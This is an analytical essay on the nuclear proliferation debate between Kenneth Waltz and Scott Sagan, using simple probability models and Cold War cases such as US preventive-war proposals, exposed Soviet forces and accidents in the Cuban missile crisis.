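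Whether the total risk rises or falls as more states acquire nuclear weapons depends on how much more careful each state becomes. If each of *n* states has a small yearly chance *p* of starting a nuclear war, the total yearly risk is roughly *n* × *p*. If the number of states grows from nine to ten, the total falls only if *p* drops by more than 10 per cent. If it grows from nine to eighteen, *p* must drop by more than half for the total to fall.

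If each new nuclear state cuts everyone's *p* by 5 per cent, the total risk keeps rising until there are about twenty nuclear states. If each cuts it by 20 per cent, the total peaks at four or five. Both cases fit the claim that nuclear states become more careful as their number grows, but a tenth state would raise the total risk in the first case and lower it in the second.

In *Proliferation and the Probability of War* (1996), Brito and Intriligator later wrote that a model can't predict whether more nuclear states will raise or lower the probability of deliberate nuclear war unless it specifies how much each state's behaviour would change. Most models in economics and political science can't do that, so Brito and Intriligator advised caution about the formal debate, which they had helped to start. They thought that accidents and other inadvertent behaviour probably mattered more.

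Bruce Berkowitz joined the debate in 1985 with an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. Woods places him among those who explain peace by deterrence alone, whereas Waltz explained it by both nuclear weapons and the number of great powers. If deterrence alone keeps the peace, the number of nuclear states matters less than who they are and whom they deter. When a country with one nuclear enemy and one non-nuclear enemy builds a bomb, the nuclear enemy has to be more careful, but the other enemy now faces a threat it can't answer. The danger may go up or down, depending on which quarrel was more likely to lead to war. This argument assumes that the new arsenal deters, which requires it to be survivable.

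All this work concerned the chance of *nuclear* war, which is zero if nobody has nuclear weapons, so the first bomb can only increase it. Waltz's claim was broader, because he also counted the conventional wars that fear of the bomb would prevent. Judging his claim means weighing those wars against the accidents.

### How pairs and accidents add up

Among *n* nuclear states there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of states. A tenth nuclear state would add nine pairs, and an eighteenth would add seventeen. The risk of an accident depends on the number of states rather than the number of pairs. The table uses an assumed 0.1 per cent chance per year of a catastrophic accident in each state, independent of the others.

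| Nuclear states | Pairs | Chance of an accident in one year | Chance over fifty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.2% | 9.5% |
| 9 | 36 | 0.9% | 36% |
| 18 | 153 | 1.8% | 59% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 9.5% | 99% |

A risk that looks negligible for one country in one year becomes large when many countries run it for decades. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, makes the same point about nuclear war in general in his lecture slides, *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2026), noting that "even a 1/1000 annual chance adds up".

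Nobody knows whether 0.1 per cent is the right figure. Today's nine nuclear states have had the bomb for roughly 500 years between them, without a catastrophic accident. If each state's yearly chance of such an accident were 1 per cent, the probability of having none in that time would be below 1 per cent. At 0.1 per cent it would be about 60 per cent, and at 0.01 per cent about 95 per cent. The record therefore makes a very high accident rate unlikely, but it doesn't show whether the actual rate would be alarming or tolerable with eighteen nuclear states.

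Near misses might narrow the range. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 historical incidents, including the Second World War, that might have threatened to turn into nuclear war. It doesn't turn the list into a probability, because some experts think many of the incidents came very close and others think none since 1945 did. Baum and his colleagues thought any estimate would require considerable guesswork.

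The calculation also gives every nuclear state the same accident risk. If nine newcomers each had a yearly risk of 0.5 per cent, while the nine existing nuclear states stayed at 0.1, the yearly total would be over 5 per cent instead of 1.8. Waltz and Sagan disagreed about whether new nuclear states would be more accident-prone than old ones.

### When would more be better?

The spread of nuclear weapons to a pair of rivals makes the world safer, on average, only if the expected cost of the deliberate wars it prevents is larger than the expected cost of the accidents it adds. Let *w* be the yearly chance of a deliberate war between the rivals without the bomb and *W* its cost. With the bomb, the chance becomes *w′* and the cost *W′*. If the new weapons add a yearly chance *a* of an accident costing *A*, the condition is

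*w* × *W* − *w′* × *W′* > *a* × *A*.

This example uses invented figures and counts only deaths. Suppose that, without nuclear weapons, two countries would have a 2 per cent chance each year of a war killing 50,000 people, which averages 1,000 deaths a year. If nuclear weapons add a 0.1 per cent chance each year of an accident killing two million, accidents would kill an average of 2,000 people a year, and the weapons would do more harm than good even if they prevented every war.

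Now suppose the war would kill ten million people and has a 0.5 per cent chance of happening each year. That averages 50,000 deaths a year, far more than the 2,000 from accidents, so a bomb that prevented all such wars would be well worth having. But if the remaining wars were nuclear and killed 40 million, halving the chance of war wouldn't be enough, because 0.25 per cent of 40 million is 100,000 deaths a year. The yearly chance would have to fall below 0.12 per cent, a cut of about three-quarters. Waltz's case is therefore strongest for rivals who might otherwise fight a very large war, and it depends on deterrence preventing well over half of those wars.

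Waltz and Sagan disagreed mainly about *w′* and *a*. Waltz thought fear of retaliation would push *w′* close to zero and that governments had every reason to keep *a* small. Sagan thought both would be higher because the weapons are controlled by "imperfect humans inside imperfect organizations" (quoted in The National Interest). He expected some officers to favour attacking a rival before its arsenal was ready, which raises *w′* during the years when the bomb is spreading. His explanation of accidents, developed from 1993, concerns *a*. They also differed about *W′*, since Waltz expected a nuclear war to end after a few warheads.

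These quantities aren't independent, so a government can't simply improve them one at a time. Wohlstetter had already noticed one example, the trade-off over alert levels. Sanaei argued that when a country's survival isn't at stake, the risk of weapons being used without the leaders' permission helps frighten an opponent. In his formal model, a higher risk makes a nuclear state better at deterring opponents, but it also makes the state's own leaders more cautious if deterrence fails. If he is right, a government that makes its weapons safer gives up some deterrence in minor disputes, because the high *a* that worries pessimists is part of what keeps *w′* low.

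The condition also adds up everyone's losses, which no government does when it decides whether to build a bomb. The country that builds it gets most of the protection, while an accident that starts a war may kill people elsewhere. A decision to build could therefore make sense for that country and still leave the world worse off.

### Allies and third parties

Counting pairs assumes that each confrontation involves only two states. Gallop (2016) points out that most theories of war between states make the same assumption, although disputes with more than two participants are about seven times as likely to become wars as disputes between two states (a probability of 0.15 compared with 0.02). Part of the difference probably arises because serious disputes attract more participants. Even so, a model of isolated pairs leaves out many of the disputes that turn into wars.

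Waltz was aware of the problem, since he attributed the long peace partly to there being only two superpowers. He denied that the spread of nuclear weapons would bring back a world of several great powers, because becoming one takes much more than a few bombs. He also thought nuclear weapons made alliances less important. Two countries can't combine their arsenals as they once combined their armies, and no country can safely let another decide whether to start a nuclear war on its behalf. But by his own account a small arsenal can deter a superpower, so a country doesn't have to be a great power to complicate other countries' calculations.

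In *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century* (2017), the political scientist Stephen Cimbala disputes Waltz's claim that allies could not drag the superpowers into war. He cites October 1973, when Israel and Egypt drew the United States and the Soviet Union into a crisis with a credible threat of war. The superpowers did not fight, so the crisis is evidence that allies can create danger but not that deterrence fails. Cimbala also objects, more broadly, that arguments that worked for two nuclear superpowers can't simply be applied to many nuclear states.

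Having several enemies also changes how many weapons are enough. A country with ten warheads and one enemy can aim them all at that enemy. If it has three enemies, it must divide them or risk having none left for the other two after a war with the first. O'Neill's survey includes a 1967 model by Herbert Scarf in which each government aims some of its weapons at each of the others. Scarf worked out conditions under which some division is stable, meaning no group of governments could do better by changing its own targeting. O'Neill also lists a 1989 study by Bracken and Shubik that examined every possible coalition of the nuclear powers. Nine states form 36 pairs but 502 groups of two or more, so such a study quickly becomes unmanageable as states are added.

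### An attack from an unknown source

A third party might also deliberately start a war between two others, which strategists call catalytic war. When the United States and the Soviet Union were the only nuclear powers, each would have known where a nuclear attack came from. With three nuclear states, any of them could try to set the other two against each other. With nine, each of the 36 pairs has seven possible instigators, which makes 252 combinations, and with eighteen there are 2,448. Few of these combinations are plausible, but their number grows faster than the number of pairs. Schelling (1960) mentioned predictions that petty dictators might soon be able to frighten the superpowers with a nuclear explosion.

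The methods Waltz suggests for hiding a small force, which help a weak state's weapons survive, could also help an attacker avoid blame. Radar and satellites can trace a missile to the country that launched it, but they can't trace a bomb that arrives by truck or small boat.

Waltz replied that adding nuclear states also adds possible retaliators, which strengthens deterrence. In the earlier example, a 0.1 per cent chance of retaliation is enough to stop an attacker. If the victim has only a 0.05 per cent chance of hitting back, the attacker may go ahead. But if eight other states each have an independent 0.1 per cent chance of retaliating, the total chance of retaliation rises to about 0.85 per cent, which is enough to deter the attacker.

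It is hard to explain why the other eight would join in, since Waltz himself expected small nuclear states to protect only themselves. Woods notes that Waltz did think the Cold War had shown that deterrence could cover vital interests abroad more easily than most people supposed. That helps a victim with a committed ally, but not one whose fate no other state considers vital.

An attacker who stays hidden would escape retaliation from the victim and all eight others. Waltz's argument still partly holds here, because the attacker would have to be almost certain of never being found out. A 5 per cent chance of discovery is enough to deter a ruler who has a country to lose, provided that discovery would bring retaliation. It does much less to deter a terrorist group with no cities of its own. Bunn counts about twenty seizures of stolen plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and notes that both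 al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to get nuclear weapons.

Deterrence can't stop a government from mistakenly blaming another state for an explosion that no government ordered. Baum and colleagues include this among their routes to nuclear war. The victim mistakes a terrorist bomb or an accidental detonation for an attack and launches what it believes is retaliation but is really a first strike. Bunn thinks an accident is more likely to happen during a crisis, and more likely to lead to escalation. With nine nuclear states, one that had lost a city would have eight others to suspect, and in a crisis it would probably suspect the one it was already quarrelling with.

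## 1994–1995: Sagan on preventive war and on forces that only seem survivable

Waltz, like the models of the early 1980s, treated each nuclear state as a single decision-maker weighing gains against losses. Sagan thought this was the weak point in the optimists' case. He made his argument in the journal *International Security* in 1994 and revised it as *More Will Be Worse*, his half of the 1995 book with Waltz. Earlier critics had mostly argued that deterrence might fail in a particular region, or that some ruler might be too unstable for it to work. Knopf (2002), in *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate*, explains that pessimists began looking for a more general theory because they had no direct evidence for their worst fears. No two nuclear states had ever fought a full-scale war, so pessimists needed a reason to think that the good record was partly luck.

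### What a state should do and what it will do

Sagan found his reason in organization theory, the study of how firms, government agencies and armies make decisions. Nobody in a large organization can think through every problem afresh, so people follow standard procedures, accept the first option that seems good enough, and look for trouble where they were trained to look. They may also pursue a narrow target so hard that they forget its purpose. Social scientists call this bounded rationality, meaning that people try to act sensibly but have limited time, information and coordination.

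Organizations also contain groups that want different things. Sagan quoted the sociologist Charles Perrow as writing that sales and production departments conflict in all firms, as do doctors, nurses and administrators in hospitals. In the armed forces, the crews who operate a weapon may want something different from their commanders, and an air force may want something different from a navy. Each group can pursue its own interests rationally and still leave the country worse protected.

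Sagan's theory doesn't require a mad ruler. He agreed that governments want to avoid nuclear war, but he accused Waltz of confusing what rational states should do with what real states will do. Waltz had written in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that his theory did not require states to be rational, because those that do badly will either copy the successful ones or "fall by the wayside". Sagan replied that a nuclear state falls by the wayside by using its weapons, which makes everyone else suffer too.

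Sagan set three requirements for stable deterrence. A state that has the bomb must not launch a preventive attack while its rival is still building one. Both must then build forces that can survive a first strike. Neither arsenal may be prone to accidents or unauthorized use, a subject on which he had already written a book.

Most of Sagan's evidence came from the United States, partly because more of its records are open. He considered it a hard case for his theory because American officers are highly professional and firmly controlled by civilians. If they had these failings, officers elsewhere would probably have them more strongly. That inference is more convincing for careless routines than for preventive war. American generals could imagine winning a war in the early 1950s because the United States had a much larger arsenal than the Soviet Union. An army with ten warheads has less reason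 to think it could defeat a rival with about as many.

### Why officers might want the war now

Waltz thought a preventive attack was unlikely at every stage. Before the rival has a bomb, an attacker does not have to fear nuclear retaliation, but it will have to bomb again or occupy the country unless it destroys the whole programme. Once the rival might have even a few bombs, the attacker risks losing its own cities.

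Sagan gave five reasons why officers might view preventive war more favorably than civilians do. They are more likely than civilians to think that war is inevitable in the long run, partly because of who joins the armed forces and partly because of how they train. They learn to define victory as defeating the enemy's forces, which leaves out the diplomatic, moral and political costs. They prefer to attack, because an attacker can follow its own plan while the enemy improvises. They plan for the next campaign rather than the years after it, and they regard running the post-war world as the politicians' job.

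The inequality for a pre-emptive attack, *p* × *D* > *S*, also shows why these attitudes matter for a preventive one. Here *p* is the chance of a later war, *D* is the harm that war would do, and *S* is the harm from fighting now, while the enemy is weak. If *D* is 100 and *S* is 30, an officer who thinks an eventual war is 90 per cent likely expects to lose 90 by waiting, so he prefers to attack. A civilian who puts the chance at 20 per cent expects to lose 20 and prefers to wait. If the civilian also counts a harm of 50 from losing allies and governing a ruined enemy, *S* rises to 80, and he would have to be more than 80 per cent sure of war before he attacked.

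### Plans against the Soviet Union

American officers began to argue for striking first almost as soon as the Second World War ended. In a top-secret report of September 1945, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that the United States could not let an enemy strike first once the enemy's forces were clearly gathering. That is closer to pre-emption than to preventive war, but after the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, some people wanted a war simply because the Soviet Union was growing stronger. Sagan's list of those who called for preventive war in the Truman years includes civilians such as the philosopher Bertrand Russell, the mathematician John von Neumann and Truman's navy secretary, Francis Matthews.

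Truman's officials rejected preventive war in April 1950 in NSC-68, a secret strategy review. They doubted that an atomic attack would make the Soviet government surrender, and thought its forces could still dominate most or all of Europe and Asia. They also expected many Americans and most allies to find such an attack repugnant. That September, Major General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air Force's war college, told a *New York Times* reporter that he could destroy Russia's "five A-bomb nests in a week". Sagan (2001), in *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia*, adds that Anderson thought he could explain to Christ that he had saved civilization. Truman's administration dismissed him. Several other generals, including Curtis LeMay, the head of the bomber force, continued to express sympathy for preventive war in private.

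The argument for preventive war returned under Eisenhower. On 21 August 1953, nine days after the Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear device, General Nathan Twining, the Air Force chief of staff, sent the other chiefs a memorandum called "The Coming National Crisis". He warned that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy the United States, leaving Americans dependent on the whims of "a small group of proven barbarians". If the United States could not achieve its aims by other means before then, he wrote, the armed forces must be ready to support decisions that might involve general war. Sagan later described the memorandum as recommending a preventive attack. The passage he quotes is a little more guarded, but it points clearly enough toward one.

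Officers at the Air War College worked out a more detailed scheme, Project Control, in 1953 and 1954. The United States would take control of Soviet airspace and threaten massive bombing unless Moscow withdrew its troops from Eastern Europe, gave up its alliance with China and dissolved the Cominform, the body through which it directed foreign Communist parties. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, responded enthusiastically when he heard the plan in July 1954. State Department officials called it "simply another version of preventive war". Also in 1954, a study group working for the Joint Chiefs recommended deliberately bringing on a war before the Soviet Union had enough thermonuclear weapons to threaten the American mainland.

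By November, the chiefs had accepted that preventive war was against official policy, but Radford still told the National Security Council that the chiefs could guarantee success in a nuclear war only if it came before the Soviet Union achieved "atomic plenty".

According to Sagan, Eisenhower had no moral objection to preventive war. But he doubted that war was inevitable, since deterrence might hold and the Soviet system might collapse from within. He also thought that winning would be a disaster. In June 1954 he asked a group of officers to imagine the land from the Elbe to Vladivostok without government or communications, "just an area of starvation and disaster", and asked what they would do with it. He also feared that the war would leave America itself with a dictatorship. In the inequality, he put *p* lower and *S* much higher than his generals did.

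These records fit poorly with Waltz's view that even a "rudimentary" arsenal would end any sensible case for preventive war. Senior American officers were still making that case four or five years after the Soviet Union acquired atomic weapons. They were in a hurry because they expected that a large enough Soviet arsenal would rule out the attack. They disagreed with Waltz much more about how many weapons are enough to deter than about whether weapons deter at all.

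### China as the target

In the early 1960s, before China's first nuclear test, the Joint Chiefs told civilian leaders that a conventional attack on China's nuclear sites was feasible, and recommended that they consider using nuclear weapons as well. Senior State Department officials thought a nuclear China would remain weak and cautious, and that an unprovoked attack would harm America's reputation.

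The case of China fits Sagan's contrast between soldiers and civilians less neatly than the debates under Eisenhower do. Officials in both the Kennedy and Johnson administrations liked the idea of a preventive attack on China's nuclear program well enough to ask the Soviet Union to join in, or at least not to interfere. The Soviets refused. Fear of Soviet retaliation was then a major reason the officials decided not to attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

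In 1969, after fighting on the Soviet–Chinese border, the roles were reversed. The Soviet air force went on alert and practised bombing targets built to look like Chinese nuclear facilities. The Politburo did not approve an attack, which Sagan attributes partly to an American nuclear alert that suggested Washington might strongly oppose one. He and the historian Jeremi Suri later concluded, in *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (2003), that President Nixon had ordered the alert to pressure Moscow over Vietnam. Nixon wasn't trying to protect China, but the alert may still have worried Soviet leaders.

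China had nuclear weapons by then, so Moscow was considering the kind of attack that Waltz thought no sensible government would risk. Moscow's restraint is consistent with Waltz's theory, but it is also consistent with Sagan's, because the political leaders rejected the attack the military had prepared.

### Are officers really more warlike?

Civilian leaders rejected all these proposals, and Sagan conceded that the United States never came close to launching a preventive war on the Soviet Union. He argued that the narrow military case might have won if Truman and Eisenhower hadn't had wider concerns, and that some future nuclear states will have no one who can overrule the generals. That may be right, but we can't infer from a record of refusals alone how often a government without strong civilian control would have agreed.

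Eisenhower also poses a difficulty for Sagan's argument, because he rejected the generals' reasoning most firmly despite having spent nearly all his working life in the army. If selection and training made officers favour preventive war, he should have favoured it too. His case suggests that responsibility matters more, since a president, unlike an air force planner, has to deal with the ruined country after the victory. This objection weakens Sagan's fifth reason, that officers keep to a narrow job, less than it weakens his first. The fifth reason also implies that a general who seizes power might become more careful, because he would then be responsible for the post-war world.

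Waltz thought soldiers were no more likely than civilians to recommend force in a crisis. Richard Betts had found in *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (1977) that American military advisers were generally no keener than civilians to intervene, though they wanted to use more force once the fighting had started. Sagan granted that this might be true of interventions in general, and noted that Truman's senior military and civilian advisers alike opposed using the atomic bomb in Korea in November 1950, after China entered the war. But he thought preventive war was different, because an officer who would rather not fight at all may still want a war he considers inevitable to come early.

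Betts studied officers who answered to civilians. Sechser (2004), in *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone than Statesmen?*, statistically compared states with and without civilian control and found that those under military rule were significantly more likely to start armed conflicts. American officers may be cautious because civilian leaders can punish them for a failed military venture, not because soldiers are cautious by nature, which would reconcile Betts's findings with Sagan's fears.

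Sechser's result supports Sagan's general point about civilian control, but the data cover military action of all kinds, and very little of it was a preventive attack on a nuclear rival. A dangerous neighbourhood might also produce both military governments and wars, without either causing the other. Political scientists who have since compared military regimes with civilian dictatorships disagree about which start more conflicts, so civilian dictators aren't clearly safer than generals.

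The preventive attacks that governments have made on nuclear programmes, such as those in Iraq and Iran, don't match Sagan's pattern well either. The best-known attacks were ordered by elected leaders and used conventional weapons. Waltz noted that President George W. Bush called a nuclear North Korea "unacceptable" and then quietly accepted it, because attacking its facilities would have been worse. Sagan's evidence is good reason to expect officers in a nuclear state to propose a preventive war. Whether anyone will approve it depends on who rules the country and how much harm they think the war would do.

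### Why a military might leave its weapons exposed

Waltz was just as confident that states would hide and move their weapons, since no state wants a force that an enemy can destroy. But he also thought both superpowers had built far more weapons than they needed, which he blamed on "decades of fuzzy thinking" in Washington and Moscow. Sagan asked why such thinking couldn't also lead a government to build weapons that were too exposed to attack.

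Sagan expected armed forces to neglect the survivability of their nuclear weapons for several reasons. Shelters and missile-carrying trains cost money that officers would rather spend on more missiles and aircraft. Hiding weapons may require new kinds of units, which existing ones resist. Officers who plan to strike first, or to launch on warning, see little need for weapons that can survive an attack, so a preference for offense makes both preventive war and vulnerable forces more likely. Fixed routines reveal hiding places, because an enemy who has seen one base can recognize the next. Finally, organizations tend to learn from failure, and a military may not discover that its nuclear force is vulnerable until someone attacks it.

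The early American bomber force fits this account closely. In the mid-1950s, Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, planned to send them to overseas bases near the Soviet Union in a crisis. Its officers had formed their habits in the Second World War, when their long-range bombers' bases were not being bombed. Regulations made the bases more vulnerable by requiring buildings to be close together to save on pipes and roads. Civilian analysts at RAND, where Wohlstetter worked, showed that a surprise attack could destroy the force on the ground. The command's officers resisted, partly because they feared embarrassment before Congress and more outside interference. The plans changed only after the analysts bypassed them and went to Air Force leaders, who moved the bombers to bases in the United States and had them refuel in flight.

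Polaris had a similar history. For decades, missile submarines have been the hardest American weapons to destroy, yet the navy's leaders didn't want them. They feared losing money meant for ships and thought that Strategic Air Command should pay. Even the submariners were unenthusiastic, since they saw their job as sinking ships with torpedoes. The programme's supporters inside the navy had to seek help from a panel of civilian scientists, the Killian Committee.

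Sagan also cited the slow development of long-range missiles. As late as 1956, LeMay ranked them sixth among the Air Force's priorities, behind four aircraft and a cruise missile. This is good evidence that bomber pilots favored bombers, but it has less to do with whether the force could survive an attack, because the first long-range missiles were easy to destroy. A better example is the large MX missile of the 1980s. Air Force leaders fought hard for the missile but cared much less about the expensive schemes for protecting it, such as moving it by rail.

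In all these cases the United States ended up with survivable forces, as Waltz would have predicted, but it took years and the involvement of outsiders.

### Secrets that routines gave away

Soviet crews repeatedly revealed weapons that their government was trying to hide. In Cuba in 1962, they laid out anti-aircraft missile batteries in the same Star of David pattern they used at home, and American analysts recognized it. Analysts found missile silos inside the Soviet Union by looking for triple fences and for roads with unusually wide bends, which long missiles needed. The fences protected the warheads from thieves and saboteurs in peacetime but also made the weapons easier to attack.

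The most striking case involved Soviet missile submarines. In the early 1970s, the Soviet navy sent messages to their base at Petropavlovsk, on the Pacific coast, through a cable under the Sea of Okhotsk. It left many messages unencrypted because it assumed Americans could not get into those waters. A sign on the beach warned fishermen not to anchor near the cable. The crew of the American submarine *Halibut* found and tapped the cable. The US Navy thereby obtained the patrol orders of the Soviet missile submarines in the Pacific, and Sagan writes that an American attack submarine could then follow each of them. Soviet commanders went on trusting the cable until an American spying for Moscow revealed the tap.

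The Soviet Union could survive a mistake like that because it had other submarines in the north and more than a thousand missiles on land, but the same mistake could have been fatal for a country whose entire deterrent was at sea.

Egypt's air force in 1967 had no nuclear weapons, but it shows what can happen to a force that only seems secure. It had more than twice as many combat aircraft as Israel, and President Nasser publicly said that Israel's fear of them deterred war. During the crisis, though, crews parked most of the aircraft wing-tip to wing-tip, which made it easier to launch an attack but left the aircraft much more vulnerable to one. Fighters patrolled at dawn, when commanders thought an Israeli attack most likely, and always landed at 7.30. The Israelis, who had watched this routine, attacked at 7.45, while the pilots were at breakfast.

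China is Sagan's main example of a new nuclear state. It tested a bomb in 1964 but, by his account, had no secure second-strike force until the early 1980s. It introduced hidden mobile missiles in 1980, intercontinental missiles in 1981 and submarine missiles in 1982–83. China can't have felt safe in the meantime, given the Soviet threats of 1969. Technical problems and the turmoil of the Cultural Revolution caused some of the delay. But the officers who controlled the missiles also kept asking for more missiles without pressing for better protection. Crews learned to camouflage missiles and keep them in caves only after Mao approved a weapons institute's proposal in 1975.

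Both sides can use this case. Caves and camouflage are cheap, which supports Waltz's view that hiding weapons is easy. But China waited eleven years to use them properly, which supports Sagan's view that militaries may not do the easy thing. Yet nobody attacked China in that time, even though its force was exposed and one superpower had rehearsed the attack. China's leaders may also have believed, like Waltz, that a rough chance of retaliation was enough for the time being.

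### One discovery and ten warheads

The Okhotsk cable was a common-cause failure, because a single tap exposed many submarines at once. In the earlier example, an attacker with a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of ten warheads leaves at least one intact 65 per cent of the time. Now suppose there is also a probability *c* that one discovery, such as a tapped cable or a stolen list, exposes all ten and lets the attacker destroy them. Counting survival alone, the chance of retaliation from *n* warheads is

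*q* = (1 − *c*) × (1 − 0.9^*n*).

If *c* is 50 per cent, *q* falls from 65 to 33 per cent. The table compares ten warheads with a hundred. Its last column shows how large the loss must be, relative to the gain, for ten warheads to deter.

| Chance that one discovery exposes everything | *q* with 10 warheads | *q* with 100 warheads | Loss needed to deter with 10, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
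| 0% | 65% | almost 100% | 0.5 |
| 50% | 33% | 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 6.5% | 10% | 14 |
| 99% | 0.65% | 1% | 153 |

Building ten times as many warheads does little good once *c* is high. A government in that position would do better to add a second, separate method of hiding or communicating. Sagan's point about budgets matters here because an organization that wants more weapons will spend its money on the number of warheads, the part of the formula that helps least.

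Waltz could answer that even 0.65 per cent may be enough. But these averages combine two very different situations, and a government knows whether it has tapped the cable. With *c* at 50 per cent, an attacker faces either a 65 per cent chance of retaliation or almost none, and it can wait until it knows which. The defender may go on believing that it is safe, as Soviet commanders did.

Then only the attacker's doubt about its own information protects the defender. If the attacker has the list but thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that it is out of date, and the chance of retaliation would then be the usual 65 per cent, the overall chance of retaliation is about 1.3 per cent. That still deters if the loss is more than about 76 times the gain. Sagan's examples show that a whole force can be exposed without its owner knowing, but they don't show an attacker sure enough of this to risk its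 cities. In the one case where the attack took place, in 1967, the defenders had no nuclear weapons.

### Do new nuclear states repeat the superpowers' habits?

David Karl, one of the optimists who answered Sagan, doubted that Cold War stories were a good guide to poorer countries with small arsenals. Karl (1996), in *Does nuclear proliferation really matter?*, examined the Soviet–Chinese and Indian–Pakistani rivalries and reached a "cautious optimism" about a world with more nuclear states. He found that nuclear weapons restrained the rivals, though the weapons seemed to have encouraged low-level fighting between India and Pakistan.

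Karl (2001), in *Lessons for Proliferation Scholarship in South Asia*, explains why poverty might make nuclear rivals safer. Two countries with equally small arsenals have few weapons to attack each other's with, even though small arsenals look like tempting targets. If one side has ten warheads and needs two for each target, it can strike only five of the other side's ten. A country that can't afford elaborate warning systems also can't launch its missiles in response to a false alarm from one.

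Simple forces have their own weaknesses. Karl himself notes that until 1995 India apparently kept all its unassembled warhead components at a single research centre near Mumbai. This made them easy to control, but one successful attack might have destroyed them all.

Sagan also admired some of this simplicity. He wanted the United States and Russia to become more like the newer nuclear states, with very small forces, civilians in charge of the warheads, and weapon components stored away from the missiles and aircraft. He valued these arrangements for their safety but feared that new nuclear states would abandon them as their arsenals grew. Karl thought limited money and cautious strategy would slow that growth.

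The National Interest's reviewer found Sagan's position odd because, if bad management is the only problem, well-managed weapons would make the world safer, which is most of what Waltz had claimed. Sagan's answer is that good management is hard to spread to other countries. The United States could help new nuclear states protect their weapons, but it would seem to approve of proliferation, and those states' officers wouldn't want to reveal their weak points to a foreign power. Washington could also encourage civilian control, but he expected such efforts to work best "precisely where they are least needed".

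Knopf adds that a theory can be right more often than its rival and still be a dangerous basis for policy if one of the few cases it gets wrong ends in nuclear war.

Sagan has since shifted some of his attention from generals to dictators. In *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, Narang and Sagan (2022) accept that nuclear weapons have made governments more cautious but doubt that the conditions for stable deterrence hold anywhere except between the United States and Russia. They worry most about rulers who face few checks at home. Such rulers are more likely to want the bomb but less likely to succeed in building it, because they tend to weaken the bureaucracies that a large scientific project needs. Kim Jong Un's North Korea succeeded anyway, but hiding a bomb and keeping it under control are different tasks from building one.

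## 1993–1997: Sagan on accidents, and the replies

Sagan's remaining requirement for stable deterrence was that nobody should set off a nuclear weapon by accident or without permission. Waltz had dealt with this in a few lines and called deterrence "a considerable guarantee against accidents". Sagan had spent several years studying declassified American records, and became convinced that even an organization desperate to avoid accidents will have them.

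### Why careful organizations have accidents

Sagan took his explanation from Charles Perrow, the sociologist whose work he had also used on quarrels inside organizations. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. His normal accident theory applies to systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that the parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't easily see. Tight coupling means that the steps follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack, so one failure spreads before anyone can stop it.

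Perrow started from the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania in 1979. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but somebody had left their valves shut after maintenance. A relief valve opened to let out pressure and stuck open. The operators thought it had closed, because a light on their panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. They misjudged how much water was in the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Each fault was minor, but nobody had foreseen the combination.

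Organizations can usually cope with either complexity or tight coupling alone. A university is complex, but it has time to correct its mistakes, and a dam is tightly coupled, but engineers understand how it works. Sagan thought a large nuclear arsenal had both properties. Radars, command posts, bombers and missiles affect one another in more ways than any one person can follow, and planners couple them tightly so that they can retaliate before enemy missiles land.

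In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan added politics to Perrow's theory. The head of an organization may put safety first while people below care more about output, the size of their unit or their next promotion. When something goes wrong, leaders have good reason to blame the operator, because this clears them and sacking one person is easier than changing a bad procedure. Operators know this, so they keep quiet about mistakes when they can, and the organization doesn't get the information it needs to learn.

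### Three remedies and how they backfire

Sagan argued against high-reliability theory, which came largely from researchers at Berkeley such as Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts. They studied organizations that run dangerous technology with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, to find what they had in common. Sagan grouped their remedies into backups for important parts, learning by trial and error, and a strong safety culture. *High reliability organizations* (2019), a summary of the field, also lists constant training, imagining possible failures, and letting the people closest to a danger act at once.

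Backups work well only if they fail independently. Suppose two warning systems each give a false alarm on one day in a thousand. If they are independent, both will do so on the same day about once in a million days. But if a single event sets off both on one day in ten thousand, the risk of a double false alarm is about a hundred times higher. Officers who believe the lower figure will treat two alarms as proof of an attack.

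Extra safety devices can also cause accidents. Suppose an organization faces one emergency a year. Each device has a 1 per cent chance of failing in the emergency and, separately, a 0.01 per cent chance each year of causing an accident itself. The yearly risk is about 1 per cent with one device, 0.03 per cent with two or three, and 0.04 per cent with four. Sagan thought organizations often add the fourth anyway, because after an accident they must appear to be doing something, and because the unit that runs the new device gains money and people.

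Organizations can't learn by trial and error when operators hide their errors. A strong culture may make this worse, since loyal members protect the organization's reputation, dismiss outsiders and sometimes cover up errors. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) also doubt that the high-reliability findings are much use for complex, high-risk systems.

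### October 1962

Strategic Air Command should have been an easy case for high-reliability theory. It had plenty of money and strict discipline, and everyone in it had an interest in avoiding nuclear war. Its bombers flew about 20 million miles on airborne alert during and just after the Cuban missile crisis without a reported accident, but Sagan found a less reassuring record elsewhere.

At the start of the crisis, the command secretly put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. It then launched the tenth over the Pacific because the test was already scheduled. Nobody responsible had considered how this might look to Soviet intelligence. An observer who knew about the warheads and saw a long-range missile leave the base could easily have concluded that the war had begun. Some officers followed the alert plan, others followed the test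 schedule, and nobody considered the two together, so the danger arose without any equipment failing.

At the height of the Cuban missile crisis, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana committed a serious breach of the safety rules by rigging the controls of their Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them immediately and on their own. When investigators arrived after the crisis, somebody altered the evidence, so higher commanders never learned that a few officers had given themselves the power to start a nuclear war.

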